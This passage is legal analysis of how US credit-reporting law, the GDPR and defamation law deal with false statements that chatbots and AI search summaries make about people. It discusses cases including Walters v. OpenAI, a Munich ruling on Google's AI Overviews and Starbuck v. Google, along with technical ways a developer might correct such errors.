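The accuracy duty applies before anyone complains, and Sessa sued without first reporting the error to TransUnion. Most people, however, use the Act's dispute process, which has fixed deadlines:

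1. A lender, landlord or employer that rejects someone because of a report must send a notice. As the FTC explained in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the notice tells the person that they can get a free copy from the agency and dispute any errors. They have 60 days to ask for the copy.
2. The person tells the agency what is wrong. The agency must investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days. It can take up to 15 more if the person sends additional relevant information during that time.
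3. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the agency must notify the company that supplied the information, which the law calls a furnisher. A bank that reports a missed loan payment is a furnisher.
4. The furnisher must investigate, review what the agency sent and report back before the agency's deadline. If it finds an error, it must also tell the other nationwide agencies to which it gave the information.
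5. The agency must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify. It then has five business days to send the person the results.
6. If the person still disagrees, they can add a short statement to the file. They can also ask the agency to send a correction to anyone who recently received the report, going back two years for employers and six months for others.

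An agency may restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and the agency must tell the person within five business days of restoring it.

Even without a dispute, furnishers may not supply information that they know or have reasonable cause to believe is inaccurate, and they must correct information they later find to be wrong. But a consumer can sue a furnisher only for mishandling a dispute that came through an agency, so someone who complains only to the furnisher may have no case against it.

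The damages depend on the agency's state of mind. If it was negligent, it pays for the losses it caused. If it violated the law wilfully, which includes recklessly, it can owe each person $100 to $1,000 without proof of loss, plus punitive damages.

A correction process is useless if nobody acts on the complaints. According to Fischer and Grant, the FTC alleged that the people-search sites Truthfinder and Instant Checkmate had a "Flag as Inaccurate" button that led to no investigation, although thousands of users pressed it. The sites' "Remove" button hid an entry from the person who pressed it but left it in the report that customers bought. The draft settlement included $5.8 million in penalties.

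### How often credit reports are wrong

The best-known measurement of errors in credit reports is a 2012 FTC study. Participants checked their reports from the three big bureaus and disputed the mistakes they found. The FTC had reports with potential errors rescored by FICO, which produces the most widely used credit score. The FTC also compared each person's reports from before and after the dispute.

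Of the 1,001 participants in the FTC's study of credit report errors, 26% identified at least one potentially material error, 21% had a report changed and 13% saw their credit score change, according to Cento Law's *Highlights From FTC Recent Study On Credit Report Inaccuracy*. For about 5%, the score changed enough to affect the interest rate a lender might offer, according to Claims Journal's *Five Percent of Consumers Had Credit Report Errors* (2013).

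A handout on the Utah Legislature's website used the same study to present credit reports as 97.8% accurate, because only 2.2% of them had an error that could change the price of a loan. This figure and the 5% figure can both be right, because the 5% counts people and each participant had up to three reports. About 50 people had a serious error on one or two of their reports, so roughly 2% of all reports had one. Someone applying for a mortgage would care more about the 5% figure, since lenders often check all three reports.

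The study could have counted too many errors or too few. An agency must delete an item that the furnisher fails to verify in time, so some changed entries may have been true. The study also did not count errors that an agency refused to correct. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes. Of these, 84 still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong, and the other 37 accepted the original information.

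Later surveys found more mistakes but are less reliable. In 2021 Consumer Reports had about 6,000 volunteers check their credit reports, and 34% found at least one error. In a similar exercise in 2024, 44% did. These surveys do not show that credit reports have become worse since 2012, because people who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer and the surveys also counted small errors such as an old address.

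### A terrorist alert based on two names

In 2011 a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, refused Sergio Ramirez credit to buy a car because he was on a "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled as* (2021). TransUnion sold an extra service that compared customers with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of people who merely shared a name with someone on the list.

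Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that most of them could not sue for damages in federal court. The Constitution requires a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete harm, and a violation of a law passed by Congress is not enough by itself. The Court found such a harm for 1,853 people because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses, which the Court compared to defamation. It found none for the other 6,332 because TransUnion had kept the false alerts in its own database, which the Court compared to writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer.

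Howe reports in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that the vote was 5–4. Justice Clarence Thomas, usually one of the Court's most conservative members, wrote the main dissent.

TransUnion had described each person as a "potential match", which was not technically false. That wording made no difference to the 1,853, because a lender who reads "potential terrorist" is likely to react much as if the report had said "terrorist". A chatbot that writes that someone "may have been" convicted of fraud could do similar damage, so hedging an accusation is a poor substitute for checking whether it is true.

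*Ramirez* would also limit federal claims over generated text. If a chatbot would call a teacher a thief but nobody has asked about that teacher, the false statement has harmed no one. If only the teacher has asked, a claim for damages would probably still fail. The teacher would need evidence that someone else received the answer, but often only the developer has the chat logs. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule on concrete harm, so some of these cases could go there instead.

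### When a generated profile is a consumer report

These duties apply only if the text is a "consumer report" from a "consumer reporting agency". The complaint in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a 2026 case about AI hiring scores, quotes both definitions. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot with web search, "Is Maria Lopez of Tucson a reliable tenant?" and the chatbot writes three paragraphs about her.

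The answer easily meets two parts of the definition. A report can be any written, oral or other communication of information. It must also bear on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living, as a paragraph on whether Lopez pays her rent does.

The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether someone is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose listed in the Act, such as renting a home. The landlord plainly intends such a use, but it is less clear whether the company expected it. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use output about a person for decisions on credit, jobs or housing, but a ban in the terms may not be enough to avoid the Act. Truthfinder and Instant Checkmate had similar disclaimers, and the FTC still treated them as consumer reporting agencies, as Fischer and Grant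 explain. But their whole business was selling profiles of people, while a general chatbot might get a question like the landlord's once in many thousands of conversations.

To count as an agency, the company must also regularly assemble or evaluate information on consumers, in return for fees or dues or as part of a nonprofit cooperative. A paid subscription probably counts as a fee, but a company that offers a free chatbot could argue that it charges nobody for the report. A system that searches for Lopez's name, collects six pages and summarises them is arguably assembling information about her. This is harder to argue when the model generates an answer without a search.

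Purpose is the most difficult element for a plaintiff to establish, because a company is a consumer reporting agency only if it assembles information in order to provide consumer reports to others. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015) partly on this ground. LinkedIn let employers search for people who had worked at the same companies as a job applicant, so that they could ask about the applicant. Tracee Sweet alleged that an employer had turned her down after using this search. The court found that LinkedIn had gathered the work histories to help its members share information about themselves, not to produce consumer reports. A general chatbot company could similarly argue that it collected web text to build a system that answers questions on all subjects.

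The Lopez answer is therefore probably not a consumer report if it comes from a general chatbot. It probably would be if a company sold the same model to landlords under the name "TenantCheck". The FCRA depends on purpose much as medical device law does, and it leaves a similar gap.

### The Eightfold lawsuit

Eightfold AI sells software that helps large employers sort job applications. Two applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the company in California in January 2026. According to their complaint, Eightfold uses its own large language model to rate each applicant's "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5, and employers often discard low-scoring applications before anyone reads them. The plaintiffs say the scores are consumer reports and that applicants had no chance to see or correct them. They allege that Eightfold draws on social media profiles, location data and internet activity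 as well as résumés. They also quote Eightfold's marketing, which mentions data from public sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub.

Eightfold denies the allegations. It says its platform "operates on data intentionally shared by candidates or provided by our customers", according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). The source of the data matters because of the word "assembling". Eightfold is more like a supplier of office software if it only compares a résumé with an employer's job description, but more like a background-check firm if it adds information from elsewhere. The company may also be able to use an exemption for reports that contain only information about the consumer's transactions or experiences with the company making the report.

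In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which shares enforcement of the FCRA with the FTC, issued guidance that supported the plaintiffs' theory. Under the guidance, a company could be assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected the data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. The Trump administration rescinded the guidance in 2025. The rescission did not change the statute, but the court now has less reason to defer to the Bureau's reading.

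Eightfold moved the case to federal court and asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to dismiss it. She heard arguments on August 4, 2026. She had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green wrote about the case in September, and no ruling appears to have followed.

TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion article, argues that a court should not stretch the decades-old FCRA to cover this technology and that legislators should decide the matter. That is a good argument against applying the FCRA to every chatbot, but it is weaker in this case because Congress chose a definition that covers "any" communication about a person's character for employment purposes. Congress was also already worried about computers. In 1970, one speaker warned of reducing people to "impersonal 'blips'" in an unthinking machine.

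Even if the plaintiffs win, the accuracy duty will be hard to apply to the scores. Nobody can readily verify that an applicant who got 2.1 out of 5 should have got 3.4, particularly if the employer never hired them, but the applicant could check whether the system listed the wrong degree or missed three years of experience. The FCRA would be most useful for correcting the facts behind a score, as long as Eightfold could identify which facts its model used.

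### Andrews's proposal to treat developers like credit bureaus

James Andrews, a professor of business administration at Ohlone College, wants to use the FCRA as a model for new legislation. In The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability*, he compares today's AI developers with credit bureaus before 1970. The bureaus told courts that they only compiled other people's information, had not "published" it, and could not verify their sources. Google has used similar defences against Robby Starbuck, an activist who sued it over false accusations generated by its AI.

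Andrews describes how Congress in 1970 required credit bureaus to use reasonable procedures, disclose their sources, and investigate disputed items or delete them. Many errors began with the furnishers who supplied the information, so Congress gave them duties too in 1996. He concludes that whoever can verify the information should be responsible for it, and that if no supplier can, the company that combines it should be. He also reports that bureaus soon stopped using unverifiable gossip from neighbours and employers, without the disruption that critics had predicted.

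The comparison between credit reports and chatbots is strongest for claims that cannot be verified. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), an agency that cannot verify a disputed item must delete it, even if nobody has proved it false. A similar rule for chatbots would stop a system from repeating a disputed accusation against a private person unless the developer could find a reliable source. This would work for an invented crime, because the developer would find no reliable source for it.

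The furnisher rules are much harder to transfer. Andrews accepts that only some training data, such as licensed news archives and medical databases, has a supplier who could check it, while text scraped from the web does not. Even if every supplier were perfect, a model could still falsely link a local politician to a bribery trial by combining true articles about each. No furnisher made that mistake, so the developer has nobody to forward the dispute to. Retrieval makes the source easier to identify, but the owner of a retrieved web page has never agreed to answer questions about it within 30 days.

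A credit bureau can find the line about a missed payment, change it and issue a new report, but a language model has no separate entry for each person that its developer could correct. Its billions of numbers jointly affect every answer. The developer also cannot confirm an error by looking it up, and has to question the model repeatedly because its answers vary. If a false accusation appears in 2% of answers about someone, an investigator who asks 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing it.

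A new law could deal with this by making the developer responsible for what the system generates about a person, regardless of what is inside the model. The developer would have to investigate the claim, prevent the system from repeating it, and test the result. This testing would cost much less than medical reviews, because software can ask the same question thousands of times. As with Pieces's summaries, 3,000 independent tries without a false accusation would support a claim that the system makes one in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to that question. Different wordings of the question would need their own tests.

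Andrews's account also leaves out the legal protection that Congress gave agencies in exchange for their duties under the FCRA. The Act shields them from many defamation, privacy and negligence claims over information disclosed under it, unless they acted with malice or wilful intent to injure. AI developers would probably ask for the same protection. A law that included it would make corrections easier to get but might make it harder to win damages from a developer that had been merely careless.

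### The GDPR's accuracy principle

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not anyone will use it to decide on a loan or a job. This includes false statements about a person. The duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. OpenAI is a controller for ChatGPT, and a bank that adds a chatbot to its website will often be one too.

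Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Controllers must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account the purpose of the processing. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. The controller normally has one month to tell the person what it has done, or up to three if the request is complex. Serious violations can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

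In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court explained that the accuracy of personal data depends on the purpose for which it was collected. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant who had failed an exam, wanted to see his script. The court held that his answers were personal data, but that he could not use the right of rectification to correct them afterwards. The script was meant to record what he knew on the day of the exam, and his wrong answers recorded that accurately.

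The ICO similarly says that, under the UK GDPR, how accurate a generative system must be depends on its purpose. It also expects developers to know whether their training data contains facts, opinions, inferences, historical information or AI-generated text about people. Respondents to the ICO's consultation, including a large AI developer, said it was impossible to verify all the personal data in a training set. The ICO accepted that there were limits but said accurate training data can reduce errors, though it cannot stop hallucinations.

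The ICO relies heavily on clear communication between developers, deployers and users about how accurate a system is. One law firm warned the ICO that if disclaimers alone were enough, developers might put less effort into making their models accurate. EU regulators have been stricter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT that reported in May 2024. The taskforce welcomed warnings that answers may be wrong but said they were not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle, because users are likely to believe ChatGPT's output about people. It also said controllers cannot use technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the GDPR, because they have to consider data protection when they design a system.

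A false answer is not automatically illegal, because the duty is to take reasonable steps. A developer that tests its system and corrects errors quickly has a better case than one that only displays a warning. But the taskforce's report gives national regulators a reason to reject "the model works that way" as a complete defense.

### noyb's complaints and the Italian fine

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested these rules with two complaints against OpenAI. It filed the first with Austria's regulator in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person but not the false date alone. A wrong birthday usually causes no loss and damages nobody's reputation, so most other laws would offer no remedy. Under the GDPR, a person can ask for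 a correction without showing any harm.

noyb filed the second complaint, about a much more serious error, in Norway in March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, had asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the rest more believable. noyb asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust its model. ChatGPT had gained web search by then and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might remain inside the model.

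Progress has been slow, partly because the GDPR usually gives the lead to the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment, which for OpenAI is Ireland. The Irish regulator received the Austrian complaint in September 2024 and was still handling it in March 2025, when noyb filed the Norwegian one. noyb directed the Norwegian complaint at OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Irish office did not make the relevant decisions.

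Italy's regulator acted before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. When it temporarily blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, it cited inaccurate answers about people among its concerns. It allowed the service to return on conditions, including that people could have false information about them corrected, or erased if correction was not technically feasible. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. The fine mainly concerned the legal basis for using personal data in training, transparency and checks on users' ages, not accuracy. An Italian court annulled the fine in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, so the case sets no precedent on false answers.

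### Three ways to correct a model

A developer that accepts a complaint like Holmen's can change what users see, what the model reads before it answers, or the model itself.

The quickest method is an output filter, which is software that checks each answer before or while the user sees it and stops the answer if it contains a forbidden name or claim. A filter on a name is easy to build but far too broad. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name that many people share. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A narrower filter would use a second model to block only answers that connect Holmen with a murder. It would allow true answers, but it could miss the accusation in another language or in an indirect phrase such as "the father in the Trondheim case".

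The developer can also change retrieval so that the system searches the web whenever a user asks about a named person, or checks a list of corrections that the developer keeps. If the list contains the public figure's real date of birth, the system can add it to the prompt, and the model will usually repeat it. This is the only quick method that gives the right answer instead of no answer. The system still has to work out which person with that name the user means, and the model sometimes ignores retrieved text. If the error came from a web page, other chatbots will keep finding it until someone corrects the page.

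The developer can change the model itself by removing false documents and training again from the beginning, but that is far too slow and expensive for a single complaint with a one-month deadline. It can instead train the existing model a little more on the correct answer, or use "unlearning" methods that try to remove a particular fact. These methods are cheaper, but they can also change the model's answers about related facts, and a correction that works for one wording of a question may fail for another. Removing documents would not necessarily have helped Holmen, because there may never have been a document that accused him.

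Whether a filter satisfies the GDPR depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply only to its inputs and outputs. On that view, a filter that reliably blocks the false answer is enough. The EDPB was more cautious in an opinion that December, saying that whether a model contains personal data varies from model to model and depends on how likely it is that someone could extract such data. If a model does contain the false information, the developer is still processing it even when the filter blocks the answer, which is noyb's objection.

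A filter also doesn't fit the word "rectify" well. Someone who asks OpenAI to correct a birthday wants the right date, and blocking all answers about them is closer to erasure. For a public figure, it also keeps true information from everyone else. The invented murder is different because there is no correct version to replace it with. A narrow filter should be enough in most such cases, if it works in every language and in the interface that other companies use to build products on the model. It would protect Holmen from the harm he complained about, and a regulator would gain little by ordering changes to numbers that no longer affect any answer.

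American law would probably accept such a filter more readily. After *Ramirez*, a false statement that never leaves the company does not give someone standing to sue for damages in federal court. But the filter must block the statement for everyone who might ask, unlike Truthfinder's "Remove" button, and it must keep working when the developer replaces the model. The FCRA restricts the return of deleted items because errors in old data tend to come back. A corrected error could also come back in a new chatbot model, which may describe the false event in words that the old filter does not recognise. The developer would therefore have to keep a list of corrected errors and test every model against it before release.

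## Defamation, where accuracy means no false and damaging statement of fact

A regulator can order a company to stop repeating a false accusation, but someone who has already lost a job or customers over it will usually want compensation as well. The traditional way to get it is through defamation law, which applies only to particular statements and sets no standard for a system's overall accuracy.

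### What a claimant has to prove

The wording varies between US states, but a claimant generally has to prove five things:

1. The defendant made a statement of fact about the claimant.
2. The statement was false in substance.
3. The defendant communicated it to at least one other person, which lawyers call publication.
4. It harmed the claimant, or was of a kind that the law presumes to be harmful.
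5. The defendant was at fault.

A statement counts as fact if evidence could prove it wrong. "She served two years for fraud" is a statement of fact, and "she is an overrated lawyer" is an opinion. A statement of fact remains one even if the speaker calls it an opinion. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court explained that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" still implies that the speaker knows facts showing that Jones lied.

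Minor errors do not make a statement false if the accurate version would have done the same damage. This rule is difficult to apply in a current lawsuit over Google's AI Overviews, brought by James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that one Overview gave him a ten-year sentence for "a marijuana and weapons conspiracy". Keene has written a memoir about his time in prison on a marijuana charge, but he says he was never charged with a weapons crime. A wrong year would not matter, but an invented weapons charge might, and a jury would have to decide whether it made him look substantially worse. Data protection law is stricter, since a wrong date of birth can be enough for a complaint.

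A defamation claim requires that the statement reached at least one person other than the claimant. This is harder to prove for a chatbot than for a newspaper, because a chatbot generates a new answer for each user, while a newspaper prints the same sentence for everyone.

Many states presume harm from certain accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime, under a doctrine called defamation per se. Tennessee does not, but its courts accept evidence of humiliation or emotional distress in place of financial loss. English law is stricter. A post on the media law blog Inforrm explains that a claimant must show actual or likely serious harm to reputation, which is hard to do if the only reader did not believe the statement.

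### Negligence and actual malice

The fault requirement depends on who the claimant is. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning the defendant took less care over the truth than a reasonable publisher would have. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court held that states may not hold publishers liable to private people without fault, and that rule still applies at least when the statement concerns a public matter.

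Politicians, celebrities and other public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, for example by publishing it despite serious doubts. The term does not refer to spite. The claimant needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases. Judge Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that a claimant suing a company must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind.

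These tests suit a newspaper, where an editor reads a sentence before printing it. Nobody at OpenAI or Google reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. A claimant therefore has to look for fault in how the company designed the system or responded to earlier complaints about similar answers.

### A journalist, a lawsuit and an invented embezzlement

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first major US ruling on these questions. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the foundation. ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first replied that it could not open his link to the suit. After further requests, it produced a summary anyway. According to a brief that the plaintiff's lawyers filed in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), ChatGPT told Riehl that the foundation's Alan Gottlieb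 was suing Mark Walters for embezzling its money. Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Riehl had good reasons to doubt the summary. ChatGPT's responses had included warnings that it could not access the internet and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. He had also seen OpenAI's general warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT produced fabricated information. Within about 90 minutes he established that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

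Judge Tracie Cason had earlier refused to dismiss the case, without giving reasons. On May 19, 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that she gave three independent reasons, so each would have been enough to defeat the claim:

- **No factual meaning to this reader.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, with his experience and the warnings he had seen, would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" about Walters without checking it.
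- **No proven fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He was also a public figure, and he had no evidence of actual malice.
- **No recoverable damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages because he had not asked OpenAI for a retraction, and presumed damages would have required actual malice.

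The case was a poor test of the law because the facts were so favourable to OpenAI. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* argues that Walters should have dropped the suit once he admitted he had lost nothing. The first reason is also fairly narrow. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) highlights Riehl's admission that he did not believe the accusation. A potential sponsor who got the same accusation from ChatGPT, without any warning about a missing document, might well have believed it.

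### Why knowing that a model makes mistakes was not enough

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would invent facts. Judge Cason replied that this "would impose a standard of strict liability", meaning liability no matter how careful the company had been. Because every developer knows that its language model will make some mistakes, Walters's rule would make a developer that had spent a billion dollars on reducing errors just as liable as one that had spent nothing. Proving negligence requires comparing the developer's conduct with reasonable care, which Walters had not done.

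General knowledge of errors does not prove actual malice either, because the accuracy of a system differs from the accuracy of a particular statement. Suppose OpenAI knows that 2% of ChatGPT's statements about people are false. If it knows only this figure, it should think any particular statement is 98% likely to be true, so it would have no serious doubts about what ChatGPT wrote about Walters.

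But a company may know much more about certain kinds of request. Its tests might show, for example, that when the model summarises a document it cannot open, 95% of the summaries are invented. A company that had seen this result should expect the next such summary to be false, and it would look much more reckless if it did nothing, even if the system's overall error rate was low. Walters presented no evidence of this kind. A future claimant should ask for the company's test results on the type of question that produced the false statement, because the average error rate across all questions will probably be too low to help.

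OpenAI also benefited from an expert witness who called its efforts to prevent errors "industry-leading", which Walters did not try to rebut. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry's practice, so it will usually meet this standard, while smaller developers may not. A developer can also be more careful than its competitors and still not be careful enough.

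### The Munich judgment on Google's AI Overviews

A year later, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over a false summary (LG München I, 2026). The case, 26 O 869/26, was decided on May 28, 2026, and concerned two AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary. Someone had searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested.

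One Overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps and unanswered letters, and advised readers on how to respond to demands for payment. It also linked the publisher to other companies. The publisher denied any such link in a sworn statement, and Google had no evidence of one. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it did not mention the publisher. The system had apparently treated two businesses as one, an error that retrieval is prone to.

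German law lets people and companies demand an end to a violation of their rights without proving that anyone was at fault. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had limited this right for search engines in two earlier cases. The first, from 2013, is the autocomplete case that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell cite as a precedent for a duty to tell the truth. Google's software had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" to people who typed in a businessman's name. The court held Google responsible in principle for the suggestions, because its own program had produced them, but only required it to act once it knew of a possible violation. In 2018 the court was more lenient about ordinary search results, requiring a search engine to act only after a specific complaint about an obvious violation. It reasoned that search engines cannot check the whole web and that the internet would be hard to use without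 them.

Google wanted the same treatment for its Overviews, but the Munich court refused for several reasons. The Overviews were Google's own statements, not a list of other people's, because Google had worded and structured them itself and they made claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could check them without contacting anyone, at least by comparing each summary with the pages behind it. People could also still find their way around the internet without Overviews by using the ordinary links.

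Google argued that users could click on the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspapers, where a front page that makes sense by itself can violate someone's rights even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an Overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check all its links.

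The court left open whether Google would have been liable before anyone complained. It did not have to decide, because the publisher's lawyers had written to Google on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers also used its online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text. The judges rejected a rule that would have required Google to act only on obvious violations. Under such a rule, the publisher might have had no remedy, because it could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusation.

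### Opinions without a factual basis

The Munich court separated fact from opinion in the Overviews' claims much as an American court would, by asking whether evidence could prove them. But the result it reached would be harder to obtain in the United States.

The claim that the publisher was known for scams and dubious practices mixed fact with judgment, and the court treated it as an opinion. German law protects opinions even when they are harsh or unreasonable. But this one rested mainly on the supposed connection with other companies, which the court treated as untrue. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual because an algorithm had generated the opinion, so it did not reflect anyone's convictions. They weighed that freedom against the damage to the publisher's business and banned the statement. They did the same with the claim about subscription traps.

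Google had to show that the damaging statements of fact were true, including the claim that the publisher kept demanding money from customers who had already paid. It pointed to complaints on review sites, but the court found that reviews by unknown users did not establish the facts. In the United States, by contrast, the claimant usually has to prove that a statement on a public matter is false.

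The publisher lost part of its case. The court did not ban the statement that it worked with a certain debt collection company, because the statement was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publisher had not shown it to be false. The court also declined to ban a statement that the publisher sold subscriptions in a dubious way and ran debt collection, because it found that neither Overview contained it. This is odd, because the screenshot reproduced in the judgment ends with almost exactly those words.

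The judgment was an interim injunction, a quick order to stop repeating the statements, and awarded no damages. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Google had argued that an order was unnecessary because the Overviews had changed, and a newer version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court granted the injunction because Google had made no binding promise and could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the old claims again. Connor reported for the broadcaster DW that the ruling was not final and that Google would appeal. No decision on an appeal appears to have followed.

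### How far the two rulings conflict

| | *Walters* (Georgia) | Munich judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | One journalist who soon knew the answer was false | Potentially anyone who made a similar search |
| Complaint to the company | Walters did not request a retraction | A lawyer's letter and an online form |
| Fault | Required | Not required |
| Harm | Walters admitted that he had lost nothing | Likely damage to the publisher's core business |
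| What the claimant wanted | Money | An order to stop |
| Possibility of checking the answer | Helped OpenAI | Did not help Google |

Most of the difference comes from the facts and the remedies. Judge Cason's concern about strict liability has little force against an order to stop, because the company does not have to pay for a mistake it could not have prevented, only avoid repeating it. If Walters had asked a German court for such an order, the lack of fault would not have defeated him, but his case would still have been weak because it involved a single answer to one reader, who did not believe it.

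The publisher would have had a better claim in Georgia than Walters did. The Overviews about it appeared in an ordinary search, and it could have argued that Google was negligent in leaving them up after a complaint. It would still have had to prove fault, and it would have needed evidence of harm to win damages. It would also have struggled to get a quick injunction, because American courts are very reluctant to ban speech before a trial has established that it is defamatory.

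The courts disagree about whether readers can be expected to check AI output. Judge Cason thought a reasonable user in Riehl's position would check it before believing it, while the Munich judges thought an Overview gives its readers no reason to check. Different facts again partly explain this, since ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the document, and the Munich court found no hint of unreliability in the Overviews. But Google's argument that everyone knows AI makes mistakes was close to OpenAI's, and only OpenAI's succeeded.

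### Three American cases against Google

The newer US lawsuits avoid some of the weaknesses in Walters's case. Robby Starbuck, the activist in Andrews's comparison with credit bureaus, sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that its AI tools generated between August and October 2025. They included claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, had a criminal record and had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools invented all 22 statements, along with the sources they cited. Google has not argued that any of the statements were true.

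Starbuck had complained to Google before the first of the 22 statements, which is dated August 14, 2025. He wrote to the company publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024 about false claims by its earlier chatbot, Bard, and exchanged emails with an employee. He also sent letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, that reached Google's legal department.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had argued that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements, had no evidence of actual malice, and had not described any harm that Tennessee law recognises. At this stage, Delaware courts assume that the claimant's allegations are true and ask only whether success is conceivable. The judge found it conceivable that the letters listed the same false statements and reached the people responsible, who then did nothing. Starbuck's fear of attacks on his family was enough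 to allege harm.

Google relied on *Walters*, but Judge Adams found it of little use because that case had ended after the parties gathered evidence. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

The ruling is weaker evidence of what Google did than it might seem. Starbuck's complaint relies partly on answers generated by Google's AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. A language model normally has no access to other users' conversations or to its developer's reasons for training it in a certain way, so both answers were probably hallucinations as well. Judge Adams accepted them only as possibilities to investigate. Two people who approached Starbuck after reading false statements about him are better evidence of publication, although he will have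 to identify them. The judge left the novel legal issues for later (Claims Journal, 2026). The case can now proceed to the exchange of evidence, and there appears to be no later ruling.

Keene's case is at a similar stage in federal court in Illinois. He says that Overviews in May 2025 described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that Google privately apologised after he complained. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported in September that the case could go forward. Keene's amended complaint, filed in October, lists further false statements up to late September 2026 and argues that Google's failure to fix them shows actual malice. Bot Mutiny reports that the court treats him as a limited public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice.

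Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, may have the strongest case of the three on damages. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* describes how the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told them that Google searches had shown the company settling a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company sued Google in March 2025, and unlike Walters, it can point to readers who believed the statement and acted on it. If the court treats Wolf River as a private figure, negligence would be enough for it to recover its actual losses. No court appears to have ruled on the merits of its claim.

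### What a general warning can do

If a one-sentence disclaimer under the chat box were enough to avoid defamation claims, a company would have little to fear from these cases. OpenAI warns users in its terms that output "may not always be accurate". According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google argued in the Keene case that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews conveyed facts, because of its disclaimers.

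AEI welcomes this use of warnings, arguing that the *Walters* ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. That is a benefit, but the ruling would reward a company just as much for printing a warning and making no effort to reduce errors. Goldman observes that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind will end.

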